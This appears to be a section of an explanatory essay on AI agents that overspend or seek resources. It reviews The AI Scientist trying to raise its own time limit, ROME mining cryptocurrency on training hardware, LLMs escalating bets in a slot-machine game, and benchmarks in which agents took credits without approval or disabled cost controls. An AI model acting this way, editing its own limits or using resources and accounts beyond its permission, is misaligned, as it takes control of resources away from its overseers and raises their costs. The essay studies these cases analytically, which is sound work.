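*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system, built by researchers at the company Sakana AI and two universities, that uses language models to plan experiments, run them and write up the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to change the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives an example in which it tried to raise the limit from two hours to four.

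This is closer to resource-seeking than the earlier cases, because the system reached a time limit and tried to get around it so that it would have more computing time to finish its work. But programmers often raise a time limit when a slow job fails, and a model trained on their code could easily learn to do the same. The system also had permission to edit the experiment's code, so it may have treated the limit as another setting it could change. Adding two hours to an unfinished experiment is also very different from accumulating computing power for its own use.

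The same project also produced examples of the other two explanations. In one run, the system wrote a program that kept restarting itself, and the number of copies grew until a person intervened. This looks like a missing stop rule. In another run, it saved its progress after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage, which looks like a misjudged cost. One system can evidently overspend for different reasons, so an explanation of one incident may not fit another.

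### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a stranger case from the training of ROME, a model meant to carry out programming and other computer tasks. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers.

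The developers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as an outside attack or a badly configured network. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals that matched the times when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. Among other things, it had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. This was not part of any of its tasks, nor was it needed to complete them.

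A misjudged cost doesn't explain the mining, because mining wasn't part of the assigned work. A broken stop rule could explain why mining continued, but not why it began. Resource-seeking is a more serious possibility here than in the other cases, since coins can pay for many things. Yet the coins would help the agent only if it could spend them, and mining took processors away from the training that was supposed to improve its performance. The evidence for resource-seeking would be much stronger if the agent had controlled the account that received the coins and had later tried to spend them.

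The mining has other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning encourages a model to try varied actions, and the agent may have reproduced a mining program like those in public code. A file or software package it was using might also have contained instructions to mine. The logs make an ordinary break-in less likely, but an agent following planted instructions would also appear to have started the actions itself. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects", which leaves the question open, because "instrumental" implies that the mining was a means to an end, while "side effect" implies that it wasn't.

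Whatever the cause, the mining raised the developers' costs, and they found it through a security alert rather than a check on spending.

### Betting more after a loss

Language models can also lose money in ways that look like greed. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine, starting with $100 in each game. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake:

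expected return on a $1 bet = 0.3 × $3 = $0.90

Each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, so the best way to keep the money was not to play. When every bet was fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

After a loss, the share of their remaining money that models bet rose by an average of 58% when they could choose the amount. With bets fixed at $10, it rose by 10%, only because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. Being able to choose again after a loss seems to have mattered more than the size of the bets. In one test with a maximum stake of $70, a small Llama model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first choice of stake, and in 85% when it could choose again every round.

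In a second game, where the models chose among losing investments, telling them to maximise the reward left the bankruptcy rate at about 19%. Asking them to set their own profit goals raised it to about 36%, and they often increased those goals as they played. A profit goal can act as a stopping rule, but not if the agent raises the goal whenever it gets close to reaching it.

These results are poor evidence of resource-seeking, since an agent that wanted money and understood the odds would have kept its $100. A broken stop rule explains them better. The models may also have misjudged the odds, which some of the instructions did not state. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the betting pattern, and do not claim that the models felt any craving. The six models are much weaker than current ones, which may recognise a losing game more reliably.

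### Tests of resource-seeking

If training a model to reach goals makes it seek resources and power, signs of this might increase as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for such a trend in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. At each stage, the model answered the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another model judged whether the answers expressed the kind of reasoning that the theory predicts.

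The share of such answers rose from 25.0% at the first stage to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. This counts against a steady increase, at least in this model. But a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The test also measured what the model wrote rather than what it did, and acquiring money was not one of its six topics.

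*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested actions in situations much closer to those of an agent with a budget. Every task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud budget was running short, and the agent could ask for more or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a job through a higher-allowance account that it was not supposed to use. In a third, it could disable a cost control that was about to end a training run.

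Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while saying that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This is the most direct evidence that some agents will break a rule to get resources for a task. It is much weaker evidence that they seek resources in general, since the shortcut usually helped with their assigned job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their label describes the action and not its cause. An agent might take the credits because it has worked out that they are useful, or because it keeps trying things until the task succeeds.

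In either case, the large effect of blocking the official route is another reason to let an agent hand over unfinished work when its budget runs out. If success is the only outcome its instructions allow, the limit may leave it with no permitted way to finish, and that condition increased rule-breaking the most in this experiment.
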